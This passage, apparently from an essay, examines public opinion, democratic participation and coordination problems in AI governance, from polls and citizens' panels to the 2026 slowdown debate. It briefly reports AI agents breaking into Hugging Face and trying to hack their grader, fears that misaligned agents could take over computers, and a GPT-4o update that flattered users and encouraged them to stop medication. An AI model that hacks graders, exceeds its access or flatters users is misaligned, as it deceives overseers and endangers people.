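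Americans agree more about regulation. In October 2026, researchers at the University of Southern California's Annenberg school, which is unconnected to the Pennsylvania centre, surveyed 2,980 people and found that 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI (Millman, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). This view was held by 68% of Republicans and 73% of people who use AI every day. Overall, 78% thought the government was doing too little to regulate data centres.

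But 59% said they did not trust the national government at all to act in society's interest over data centres, and 71% said the same of big technology companies. Since 78% wanted more regulation of data centres, at least 37% must both want more regulation and distrust the government on this issue. Support for more regulation is clear, but legislators can't learn from it who should do the regulating.

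### Superintelligence and human control

Questions about superintelligence are harder to interpret, because people have to judge something that doesn't exist yet. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about extreme risks from technology, published a poll of 2,000 American adults in which 64% said superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. That figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who might accept the technology as soon as it passed safety tests.

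A year later, over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). Some of them might accept a government project. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. These findings are compatible, because someone can want better medical software and still oppose superintelligence.

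Quinnipiac asked that September how concerned people were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, and concludes that 73% believe there is such a risk. But someone can be somewhat concerned about what "could potentially" happen while thinking it unlikely, and may not want to ban anything. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% support independent safety standards for AI companies. This finding is more useful to a legislator because a law could require such standards.

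The closest evidence on handover comes from a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, which Ortutay and Sanders (2026) describe in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. This is strong evidence that a handover would be unpopular today, but weaker evidence against the argument for one, because the pollsters didn't ask what people would want if an AI had proved that it governed better. About half gave the same rating to promoting innovation, and nobody had to say how much innovation they would give up for more control.

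People can also hold an opinion without caring much about it. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that only 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority in September 2026. That share had more than doubled since December but was still far below the shares for the cost of living and jobs. Politicians might therefore lose few votes by ignoring the 76% who want more regulation.

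### Data centres

Data centres are easier to ask about because people can picture one nearby. In June 2026, 57% of 4,531 Americans told Reuters and Ipsos they would oppose one in their community, and 14% were okay with one, according to Volcovici and Lange's *Americans wary of AI-driven data center boom, Reuters/Ipsos poll shows*.

Other pollsters got very different figures. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reports that seven in ten people told Gallup they were opposed. Nine days earlier, IREI's *Nearly half of Americans oppose AI data centers nearby* (2026) had reported 47% opposed and 38% in favour in an Ipsos poll for the property company Redfin. In August the technology think tank ITIF found 46% opposed and 26% in favour. Its report, *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), explains that the poll covered ten kinds of local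 development, which may have encouraged people to compare a data centre with other things they wouldn't want next door.

The two Ipsos polls differ by 10 points on opposition but by 24 on support. In the Reuters poll, 29% of people picked neither side, compared with 15% in the Redfin poll. One plausible explanation is that many people have no firm view and will say they support a data centre if the question nudges them to choose. CBS News found in June that few people claimed to know a lot about data centres (*More oppose than favor data centers in their area*, 2026).

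Pollsters need to repeat the same question to see whether opinion has changed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did this and found that opposition to local data centres rose from 49% in the spring to 61% in the summer. Views of AI and its regulation hardly changed over the same months. Heavy users of AI were much less negative about its effects on the country than people who never used it, but nearly as likely to oppose a data centre nearby (60% compared with 64%).

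Opposition to data centres is a poor measure of opposition to AI. Volcovici and Lange report that 77% of Americans worry about AI raising electricity prices. A family that votes against a data centre for this reason may still want the model that would have run in it. But the vote can slow that model's development anyway, so local planning decisions give people some influence over AI, though nobody designed them for that purpose.

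### Rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran Collective Constitutional AI, the exercise with about 1,000 Americans that Garrison Lovely criticised. Participants could propose a rule for an AI chatbot or vote on other people's, whereas polls ask for quick answers to fixed questions. They proposed more than 1,100 rules and cast about 38,000 votes.

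The organisers merged similar rules and kept those with support across the participants' different opinion groups. They dropped rules that divided people, such as a proposal that the AI prioritise the needs of marginalised communities. About half of what remained overlapped with the principles Anthropic already used. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained a small research model on the public's version. This model did about as well on ability tests as one trained on the company's own principles, and showed less social bias.

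The effect on models that people use was small. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic used one of the clauses to train a deployed model, though it had not promised to use any. The organisers also made the job easier by keeping only the rules that most people liked and leaving out the questions that divide people. Those are the questions for which companies need a public process, since they hardly need one to learn that people want an honest chatbot.

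In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank alternative answers to sensitive requests and explain their rankings. It then compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI drafted possible changes, adopted some and rejected or postponed others. For example, it refused to let its models mass-produce political messages tailored to particular audiences, because of the risks.

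That refusal may well have been right. A model that wrote a different message for every voter could do a lot of damage, and 1,000 people ranking chatbot answers had no special reason to think about elections. But the participants couldn't challenge the decision, and OpenAI hadn't asked them whether it should build a more capable model.

### A citizens' assembly and a 30-day consultation

A citizens' assembly gives people time to learn before they answer. When the British government held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, the campaign group Connected by Data convened a very small one, the People's Panel on AI. Its 11 members, chosen by lot, attended public events around the summit, questioned experts and then wrote recommendations. They wanted citizens to sit alongside experts and governments in a global body that would govern AI. They also wanted a campaign to inform the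 public and help for workers whose jobs changed.

The group that organised the panel chose its subject. The government had not asked for the advice and didn't have to respond to it. Eleven people are also too few to represent a country. Still, their first recommendation went well beyond how a chatbot should talk, perhaps because no company had set the question. Belgium's government convened a panel of 60 residents over three weekends in early 2024, but its conclusions were also only advice.

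In October 2025, Canada's government held a 30-day consultation on a new national AI strategy, alongside a task force of experts it had appointed. Anyone could answer the online questionnaire, and more than 11,000 people and organisations did. Many wanted stronger protection for privacy and safety. Civil society groups complained in an open letter that a month was too short and that the process favoured industry, and organised their own consultation.

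The Canadian government wrote the questions and was free to choose what went into the strategy. The people who answered chose to take part, so their answers can't show what Canadians in general think. However, voters can remove the government if it ignores them. An open consultation is also a good way to collect objections officials hadn't thought of. One reply from a nurse who has found a dangerous fault in hospital software could be more useful than 1,000 replies saying AI should be safe.

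### Is this market research?

Lovely's complaint that exercises like Anthropic's are market research draws on an article by Moats and Ganguly. The article is about ten projects that OpenAI funded in 2023 to design methods of public participation. Moats and Ganguly found that the projects shared several assumptions, including that a good method should work for very large numbers of people, focus on a single model, and produce general principles that people agree on.

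These assumptions suit a company with one product and many millions of customers, but they suit other people less well. Nurses might want to discuss whether their hospital should buy the product, and agreeing on a principle such as "be helpful" wouldn't let them do that. Moats and Ganguly would like to see other forms of participation, perhaps run by someone other than technology companies.

Organisers have two good replies. Companies usually keep market research private, whereas Anthropic published the public's rules and trained a model on them, so outsiders could see what had changed and what hadn't. Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta, add that companies and the public need to gain experience, and that taking on too much at once can backfire. They would compare a company with its own past practice rather than with an ideal.

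This is a good defense of first attempts, since a company that had never consulted anyone would probably have handled a binding vote badly. It is less convincing if the company is still asking for advice on the same narrow questions years later. Market research can also change a product, so publishing the results and using some of them doesn't fully answer the criticism. A company would answer it better by giving the public some power over a decision that could go against the company.

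### The Democracy Levels framework

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale for measuring how much power a company or government has handed to a democratic process, such as an election or a citizens' assembly. They borrowed the idea from the levels of automation in self-driving cars, in which control passes by steps from the driver to the machine. They illustrate the scale with a set of rules on how far an AI may go in persuading people.

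| Level | How the rules on persuasion come about | Real cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company writes them | Most decisions by AI developers |
| 1 | A public panel gives advice, and the company interprets it | Anthropic's 2023 exercise, OpenAI's in 2025, Meta's Community Forums |
| 2 | The panel writes the rules, which apply unless the company vetoes or amends them by a procedure fixed in advance | None of the cases described here |
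| 3 | The panel's rules are binding if they are feasible | None of the cases described here |
| 4 | A binding process starts automatically under set conditions, such as before each new model's release | Meta's Oversight Board, for individual posts |
| 5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place | None of the cases described here |

Ovadya and colleagues place Anthropic's exercise "arguably" at level 1, because Anthropic did not fix in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the public's rules. Doing so could have raised the exercise to level 2, and a binding promise to adopt the rules would have made it level 3. OpenAI's exercise belongs at level 1 for the same reason. Canada's consultation reaches level 1 at most, because the framework requires some equality among participants, and organised groups had more time and staff to respond than anyone else. The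 People's Panel had no agreed role in the British government's decisions, so those stayed at level 0.

Meta's Oversight Board shows that a high level doesn't make a decision democratic. The board's rulings on whether Meta should remove a particular post are binding, but it wasn't designed to represent the public. Its broader advice on policy isn't binding and only reaches level 1. Ovadya and colleagues therefore judge the quality of a process separately from its level. Among other things, they ask whether its members represent the people concerned, have good information and can resist manipulation, and whether the organisation can legally bind itself to the result. Moving a poor process up the scale can do harm. If Canada had promised to follow the results of its online questionnaire, any group that could organise 10,000 replies might have decided the national strategy.

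The scale also applies to one kind of decision at a time. Ovadya and colleagues give the example of a developer that puts its release decisions at level 2 and its rules for model behaviour at level 4. This is sensible, but it would let a company advertise its level 4 process for choosing a chatbot's tone while its executives alone decided what to train next. They think the case for sharing power is strongest when a decision affects outsiders who can't easily opt out and when the stakes justify the effort of asking. One of their examples is the safety threshold a model must meet before release, which none of the consultations above gave people a say in.

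### Combining people's preferences

Even an organisation that promised to do what the public wants would need a way to turn many opinions into one decision. Economists and mathematicians call the study of this problem social choice theory. Bachmann and colleagues apply it to each stage of building an AI system.

The method used to combine people's proposals can matter as much as the choice of participants. Suppose five groups have to agree on the largest acceptable difference between the rates at which hiring software rejects men and women. They propose 1, 2, 3, 5 and 20 percentage points. The average is 6.2 and the median, the middle value, is 3. If the group that proposed 20 demands 100 instead, the average rises to 22.2 but the median is still 3. Bachmann and colleagues recommend methods based on the median because they give people less to gain by exaggerating.

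They also treat the finished system as a kind of voting rule. It takes a request X and the stated preferences P₁ to Pₙ of everyone with a stake in it, and produces an output Y:

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

In one example, a chatbot helps school pupils choose a university course. Education authorities, parents' associations and eight universities each state what they want from its answers. Researchers can then test the chatbot against standards that social choice theorists use for elections. One standard, participation, requires that nobody gets a worse result by stating a preference. To test it, researchers would run the chatbot on many requests with and without one university's preferences, and count how often including them made the answer worse for that university.

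Another standard, anonymity, requires the system to treat everyone's preferences equally. Bachmann and colleagues point out that a developer can meet it by ignoring everybody. The standards are therefore useful for finding faults, but meeting one doesn't prove that the public has any control. Someone also has to decide who counts as a stakeholder and how much weight each gets. Bachmann and colleagues want this decided democratically too, for instance by a council that consults experts, but someone would then have to choose the council.

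### When the order of votes decides

Sometimes no option is the one that the public wants most. The Marquis de Condorcet described the problem in the eighteenth century, and it could easily arise with AI. Suppose three equally large groups have to choose between letting companies build a powerful system freely (build), requiring a licence (license) and stopping development for now (pause):

- The first group wants progress, and ranks the options build, license, pause.
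- The second wants careful progress, and ranks them license, pause, build.
- The third fears that a few licensed companies would end up with all the power. It ranks them pause, build, license.

Build beats license by two groups to one, because the first and third groups prefer it. License beats pause, thanks to the first and second. But pause beats build, thanks to the second and third. Whatever the government chooses, two-thirds of the public would rather have something else. If it holds two votes, whoever sets their order can choose the result:

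| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| License or pause | License | License or build | Build |
| Build or pause | Pause | Pause or license | License |
| Build or license | Build | Build or pause | Pause |

The option left until last always wins, provided everyone votes for what they prefer in each round. Pollsters could produce the same effect even with unbiased wording. If these people were asked to choose between pausing and building, 67% would choose a pause, but if they were asked to choose between building and licensing, 67% would choose building. Both results would be accurate, but a government could not decide what to do from either one.

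Such cycles aren't inevitable. If the third group ranked license above build, license would beat both other options by two to one. The middle group's favourite would win because everyone would be judging the options on a single scale, from most restrictive to least. The cycle exists only because the third group cares about the concentration of power, which that scale doesn't measure.

Discussion can make cycles less likely. Christian List and colleagues (2013) studied deliberative polls, in which a random sample of people discuss an issue before they answer, and found that discussion brought participants closer to judging the options on a single scale. This is a good reason to let people talk before they vote, but a single scale isn't always an improvement. The third group might have been right to worry about concentrated power, and a discussion that taught everyone to think only about safety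 would have hidden that problem.

### Complaints after release

All these methods collect people's views before a system exists or separately from their experience of using it. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue that this misses half of what makes a government democratic. Citizens keep judging what a government does after they first consent to it, and they can withdraw their support. People who use an AI system, or live with its effects, should likewise be able to collectively raise problems with it after its release.

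Their main example is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained online that the new version flattered them, agreed with conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Without any vote or panel, the complaints changed a model used by hundreds of millions of people, much faster than any of the formal consultations did.

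It helped that the flattery was easy to recognise and often funny, so screenshots spread quickly. Dai and colleagues contrast this with Reddit discussions of people who seemed to have developed spiritual delusions after long conversations with ChatGPT. Those discussions got no comparably decisive response. The problem was harder to fix than a bad update, but they suspect it also mattered that people described it in separate personal stories.

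Dai and colleagues propose that someone collect such reports systematically, look for patterns and act on them. American health officials do this for vaccines. One report of heart inflammation after a vaccination shows very little, but officials can investigate if such reports become unusually frequent for one vaccine. By contrast, when Americans complain about a bank to the federal consumer finance agency, the bank must respond to each complaint. But Dai and colleagues know of no case in which patterns in these complaints led to new enforcement or laws.

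A developer that collects the reports can fix its model immediately but may prefer to overlook a problem. An outside organisation that collects them has less information and can't change the model, but it can go to the press or to court. Reports can also be hard to interpret. If women send in twice as many complaints about a loan program as men, the program may treat women worse, or women may be more likely to complain.

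Reporting lets people object to a system but doesn't give them the power to withdraw it. OpenAI itself decided to reverse the update. A developer could go further by promising that an independent panel would meet whenever serious reports passed a set number, and that the developer would obey the panel's ruling. This would be a level 4 process in the Democracy Levels framework and would come closer to the consent that Dai and colleagues have in mind.

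For a chatbot with a bad personality, accountability after release is probably more useful than public consultation before it, because few people can predict how they will feel about a product they haven't tried. Consultation is more useful for a model that could help someone cause an epidemic, or for an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw after release, because complaints would come after the harm.

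### How could anyone measure "strong public buy-in"?

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement doesn't define either condition. More than 100,000 people have signed it, including AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

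The signatures show that many people care, but they can't measure buy-in, because people who disagree with a petition don't sign it. A poll would be better, though its result would depend partly on how the question was worded. With a random sample of 1,000 people, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, but the Gallup and Redfin polls on data centres, published nine days apart, differ by 23 points. An organisation that wanted to show buy-in, or the lack of it, could shift the result far more by choosing the wording than it could by getting a lucky sample.

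The result would also depend on which public pollsters asked. The United States and China build nearly all frontier models and have about a fifth of the world's people. If 80% of their people supported building superintelligence, and 40% of people elsewhere did, support worldwide would be

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%

A view held by a large majority in the countries that build superintelligence could be a minority view worldwide. Since superintelligence could put everyone at risk, there is a strong case for counting everyone's views, including those of people in countries where pollsters can't work freely.

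A credible measure would therefore need rules that people agreed on before anyone knew the results. An independent body might publish the exact question, describe the system and the evidence for its safety, and poll random samples of people in many countries. It could require, say, 60% support in every major region, in two polls a year apart, so that brief enthusiasm for a new product wouldn't be enough. Citizens' assemblies in several countries could check whether support held after participants spent a week hearing from both sides. The 60% threshold is arbitrary, but so is the two-thirds majority that many countries require to change their constitutions, which people accept because it was set before the dispute began.

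Such a test would be expensive and slow, and developers might object that no technology has ever had to pass one. They could also try to influence the result through their chatbots' answers. These are reasons to design the test carefully, but not good reasons to skip it for a system that might be impossible to withdraw.

The Statement's most important feature may be that nobody could build until the public agreed, even if the public never made up its mind. At present, companies can build unless a government stops them. In the example with three groups, the existing rule could decide the outcome by itself, because many legislatures amend a proposal first and vote last on whether to adopt it or leave things as they are. The same people with the same preferences would vote to let companies build if companies were already free to do so, but would vote to keep a ban if one were already in force.

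## Can a decision not to build something hold?

A ban on superintelligence could have overwhelming support and still fail if a developer ignored it or moved its computers abroad. People who decide that something shouldn't exist need the power to enforce the decision, and they need to make it while they can still enforce it.

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in Britain, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why it is hard to time such decisions. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 1910, for example, a city could have planned its streets around trams instead of cars at little extra cost, but hardly anyone foresaw the smog. By 1970 the smog was obvious, but many people couldn't get to work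 without a car.

Since people will often choose wrongly under this dilemma, Collingridge recommended choices that are easy to reverse. A hospital can drop diagnostic software that turns out badly if its doctors have kept practising diagnosing without it, but a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them.

In a related argument, Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the calls for a pause in 2023 came too early, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers would have something to study during a slowdown. This is a good point about information, but it leaves out the other half of the dilemma, which is how hard a pause is to enforce. A pause in 2023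 would have been less useful to researchers but easier to enforce, because developers had ordered far fewer data centres and far fewer businesses relied on their products.

### A city halts an experiment

Recombinant DNA research joins genes from different organisms, often by putting them into bacteria. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone two kinds of experiment, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. The first would give bacteria resistance genes that their species didn't already have. The second would attach genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy. The moratorium was voluntary, and scientists chose its terms.

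Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, got a say two years later. On 23 June 1976, the day the National Institutes of Health published safety guidelines for this research, the city council held its first public hearing on it. *Asilomar Goes Underground* describes how the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, turned a debate among scientists into a question of local public health. Vellucci asked the dean of Harvard's school of public health how he would feel if the work took place in his home town of Brookline, and the dean admitted he would sympathise with the mayor's position. Treating the research as a health question also mattered legally, because Massachusetts cities already had broad powers to stop anything that endangered their residents' health.

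The biologists James Watson and Paul Berg wrote to Vellucci to try to prevent a ban. After a second hearing on 7 July, the council halted the riskier experiments anyway and set up a review board of nine residents. *Asilomar Goes Underground* says the halt was for three months, while *A Controversy On Tape* says six, probably because the council extended it. The board spent five months questioning experts on both sides. It then recommended allowing the research under conditions somewhat stricter than the federal ones, and the council made those conditions law in early 1977.

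The delay gave residents time to learn before they decided, and it did no lasting damage to the city, which later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. But Cambridge could only restrict research within its own borders. It didn't allow experiments that needed the strictest containment, and in 1978 a Harvard team whose work on the human insulin gene needed that containment took the experiment to Porton Down, a British military site.

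### A country refuses to open a power station

Austria decided much later, after it had built a nuclear power station. Its parliament had ordered the station unanimously, and construction began in 1972 at Zwentendorf, on the Danube upstream of Vienna. In 1976 the government launched a campaign to teach the public about the benefits and safety of nuclear power. The campaign started a debate that led to large demonstrations against the plant in 1977.

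On 5 November 1978, when the plant was already finished, Austrians voted on a law that would have let it start. They rejected the law by 1,606,777 votes to 1,576,709, so the plant would have opened if just over 15,000 people had voted the other way. It had cost about 5.2 billion schillings, or roughly €1.4 billion after adjusting for inflation, and would have generated about a tenth of the country's electricity. Austria still made the kind of expensive late change that Collingridge had in mind.

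A result this close could easily have led to a second vote, but in December parliament banned nuclear power until 1998, so supporters of the plant had to win a majority for repeal. Some politicians tried, until the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 ended most of their support. In 1997 parliament voted unanimously to stay non-nuclear.

Chernobyl showed Austrians the kind of disaster they might have avoided. A ban on dangerous AI might never gain support this way, because if every country obeyed it, people would see the medicines and profits they had given up but not the disaster the ban had prevented.

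### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Both decisions were fairly easy to enforce, because nobody can hide a power station, and two universities could hardly run a large research programme in secret when their scientists wanted to publish the results.

| | Cambridge laboratories | Zwentendorf | Training a frontier model | Running a published open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see it? | Largely, since scientists publish | Yes | They can see the data centre but not what it computes | Rarely |
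| Who has to comply? | Mainly two universities | One group of power companies | A small number of developers | Anyone with enough computing power |
| Does one authority cover it? | The city | The Austrian state | No, because developers work in several countries | No |
| Does stopping alone protect people? | Yes, from a local leak | Yes, from an accident at this plant | Only from this developer's model | Hardly at all |

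Training a frontier model is a little like running a power station, because it needs a huge building, a lot of electricity and specialised equipment from a few suppliers. A government could therefore enforce a halt to the largest training runs in its own territory. The harder problem, shown in the last row of the table, is that a country refusing to build superintelligence gets little protection if another country builds it. Austrians, by contrast, were safer from an accident at Zwentendorf whatever their neighbours built.

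A ban on AI would also get harder to enforce every year. A nuclear reactor still costs billions, but developers keep finding cheaper ways to train models. If the cost of training a given model halved every year, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in ten years. A government might be able to track everyone who could spend $1 billion, but not everyone who could spend $1 million. A halt of a few years is therefore much more realistic than a permanent ban.

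### Why developers race

Developers may build a system they would all prefer not to exist, because each expects the others to build it. Suppose there are only two developers, you and one other, who faces the same choice. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for you.

| | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **You build** | 4 or 2 | 1 |

If building alone gets you 4, you do better by building, whatever the other developer does. You get 4 instead of 3 if it holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if it builds. The other developer reasons the same way, so both build and get 1, although both could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each developer does better by breaking it.

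Building alone might pay only 2 if the system is dangerous to everyone, including the people who build it. You would then prefer to hold back if the other developer does, since 3 is more than 2, but you would still build if it builds. This is an assurance game, in which each developer holds back if it is confident enough that the other will. If the other holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p to you on average, and building is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. You should hold back if

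3p > 1 + p, or p > 1/2

If building alone is worth b, the condition becomes p > 1/(4 − b). With b at 2.8, you would have to be more than 83% sure that the other developer will hold back. Once b reaches 3, you have no reason to prefer holding back, even if you are certain the other developer will.

Developers' beliefs about the danger therefore matter a great deal. Evidence that a system could escape its makers' control lowers b for anyone who accepts it, and can make an agreement possible without a new law. But a developer that expects to control the system will still put b near 4, and its rivals have to guess what it believes.

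### Inspections and open-weight models

Inspections can replace some of this guesswork, and they can help even if building alone pays 4. Suppose the other developer holds back unless it catches you building, in which case it builds too and you both get 1. If it catches you in time with probability d, cheating pays on average

4(1 − d) + d = 4 − 3d

This is less than the 3 you get for holding back if d is more than one third, so with these numbers, an inspector who catches more than one cheat in three makes the agreement worth keeping. But the inspector has to catch the cheat before it gains a lead that the other developer can't close. Inspectors who count chips and measure electricity could miss a developer that improves its models on the same computers, which is more likely now that AI does part of the research.

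Open-weight models make it harder to be confident that others will hold back. A developer that stops its own training can't make everyone who has downloaded its earlier models stop too. Improving a downloaded model takes far less computing power than training it did, so inspectors would have to watch many more computers. More people would also have to keep the agreement. If ten others each hold back with a probability of 95%, and their choices are independent, the chance that all of them do is about 60%. With twenty others it is about 36%, which is below the 50% needed to justify holding back when building alone has a payoff of 2.

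Open-weight models might also lower the reward for building alone, because a lone builder has less advantage over people who already have a good free model. This could move b from 4 towards 2. But it helps only if the free models are safe enough for everyone to have.

### The slowdown debate of 2026

In September 2026 several leading developers said publicly that they were willing to slow down together. Amodei's essay gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was his alarm at the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet.

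By "pacing" Amodei means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. Training would continue. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support.
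- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and so did OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). The evaluators are to have offices, access badges and company laptops. This partly solves the problem with inspections, because someone working inside a company can notice that research has sped up, which nobody could see from outside the data centre. But evaluators can't check whether a developer is keeping to a limit until someone has set one.

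*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all responded in agreement to Amodei's essay on 12 September, the day it appeared. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that they would hold back, because a developer that meant to build alone for a reward of 4 would also want its rivals to slow down and would make the same statement. Letting evaluators in is better evidence because developers have to give something up to do it and it makes cheating riskier.

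Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. His refusal matters even if Meta isn't in the lead, because companies that slow down have to worry about any that don't. A law, however, would bind Meta too. OpenAI's Chris Lehane wrote that the company would support international methods for deciding when development should "slow or stop", but that it would work with other developers with or without government support.

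*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines such a law. It would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people, and to pace frontier AI development more generally. Amodei wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and Mowshowitz (2026) approves of this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

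In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Better inspections might make a pause feasible, but Amodei also thinks it undesirable because he expects great benefits from AI and believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. For him, the outcome worth 3 is one in which everyone slows down. People who want a ban would value a slowdown less than he does, and he would value a complete stop less than a slowdown.

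An agreement with China faces a similar difficulty. Amodei wants the United States to pursue one while keeping its chip export controls, and he wants a slowdown that preserves the American lead. China may see little benefit in a deal that keeps it in second place. If China valued holding back together at only 1.5 and building alone at 2, it would build regardless of what the United States did. A more attractive offer might include a share of the benefits or access to American chips under inspection. Export controls could slow China down without its agreement, but they also give it another reason to develop its own chips.

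### A lawsuit against slowing down together

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. Huamani reports that they argue in the complaint that rivals are not allowed to agree that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce".

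The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement, and praising a rival's essay on the same day isn't the same as making one. But if they can show it, good intentions may not protect the companies. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, low bids led to unsafe work. The Court held that a trade association can't defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

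The risk of being sued makes it harder for developers to trust one another's promises. A company needs to know what its rival will stop, for how long and how anyone can check, but a lawyer would advise against discussing these details. Amodei foresaw this problem and asked the American government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies needn't wait for a waiver before they start. That is true of sharing test results or giving evaluators access, but it is much less clear that companies could agree on a joint limit on capabilities without one.

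The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-making companies control its safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency to regulate AI. The plaintiffs have a fair point about who should decide. Four executives who can agree to slow down for safety can also agree to delay a cheap product that would hurt their profits, and the public can't easily tell which they have done. If Congress set the limit, companies that kept to it would be obeying the law, and voters could object to the limit at an election.

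### Should a careful developer stop alone?

Without a law or an agreement, a developer that thinks the race is reckless has to decide whether to stay in it. Scott Alexander, the essayist who defended handover, coined the name SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") for one answer. On this view, careful companies should stop even if their rivals don't, their worried employees should resign, and careful countries should restrict AI even if other countries keep racing.

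Scott Alexander opposes SURA. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander compares two plans. Plan A is a global pause, which he prefers but thinks unlikely. Plan C covers what to do without a pause, and depends on careful people working at the leading companies. Alexander argues that if they all leave, they give up much of Plan C's chance of success to improve the odds of a pause that probably won't happen.

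In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C. As he describes it, careful companies first race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously powerful, they agree among themselves to pause. They then put all their effort into making one system safe, and release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

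Buterin thinks this is in practice the same as racing for national dominance, because in both cases people who trust themselves build dangerous AI first. He prefers a rule that Alexander himself once defended, which is to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Plan C does badly by that rule, since almost every developer considers itself more careful than some other developer. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) summarises his worry that several such companies could see one another as threats and race even harder.

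Alexander replied that he also wants a mutual pause first and a pause among careful companies second. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes his argument that failed bargaining doesn't mean the better side should surrender. Alexander wouldn't ask Ukraine to stop fighting, or a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace offers a different comparison, in which drug cartels plan to overthrow Mexico's government and citizens arm themselves to do it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards.

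Pace's comparison is better on who has the right to decide. Ukraine's army defends people who mostly want its protection, whereas a company following Plan C would take a risk on behalf of billions of people who never agreed to it. But the Mexican government could arrest both groups, while no government today can stop every AI developer. Alexander's argument is about what to do in that situation, and a company's having no right to build doesn't show that leaving the race would make anyone safer.

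With the numbers above for the racing example, a developer facing a rival that is certain to build should build too, because 1 is more than 0, which supports Alexander. But if two developers racing each other would cut so many corners that the outcome was worth −1, holding back would be better even against a rival that builds. The choice, and the disagreement, therefore depend on whether adding a careful company makes the race safer, for instance because it shares its safety methods, or more dangerous because it makes everyone hurry. Amodei acknowledges both effects, saying that other companies copy Anthropic's good practices but that being ahead also speeds up the field.

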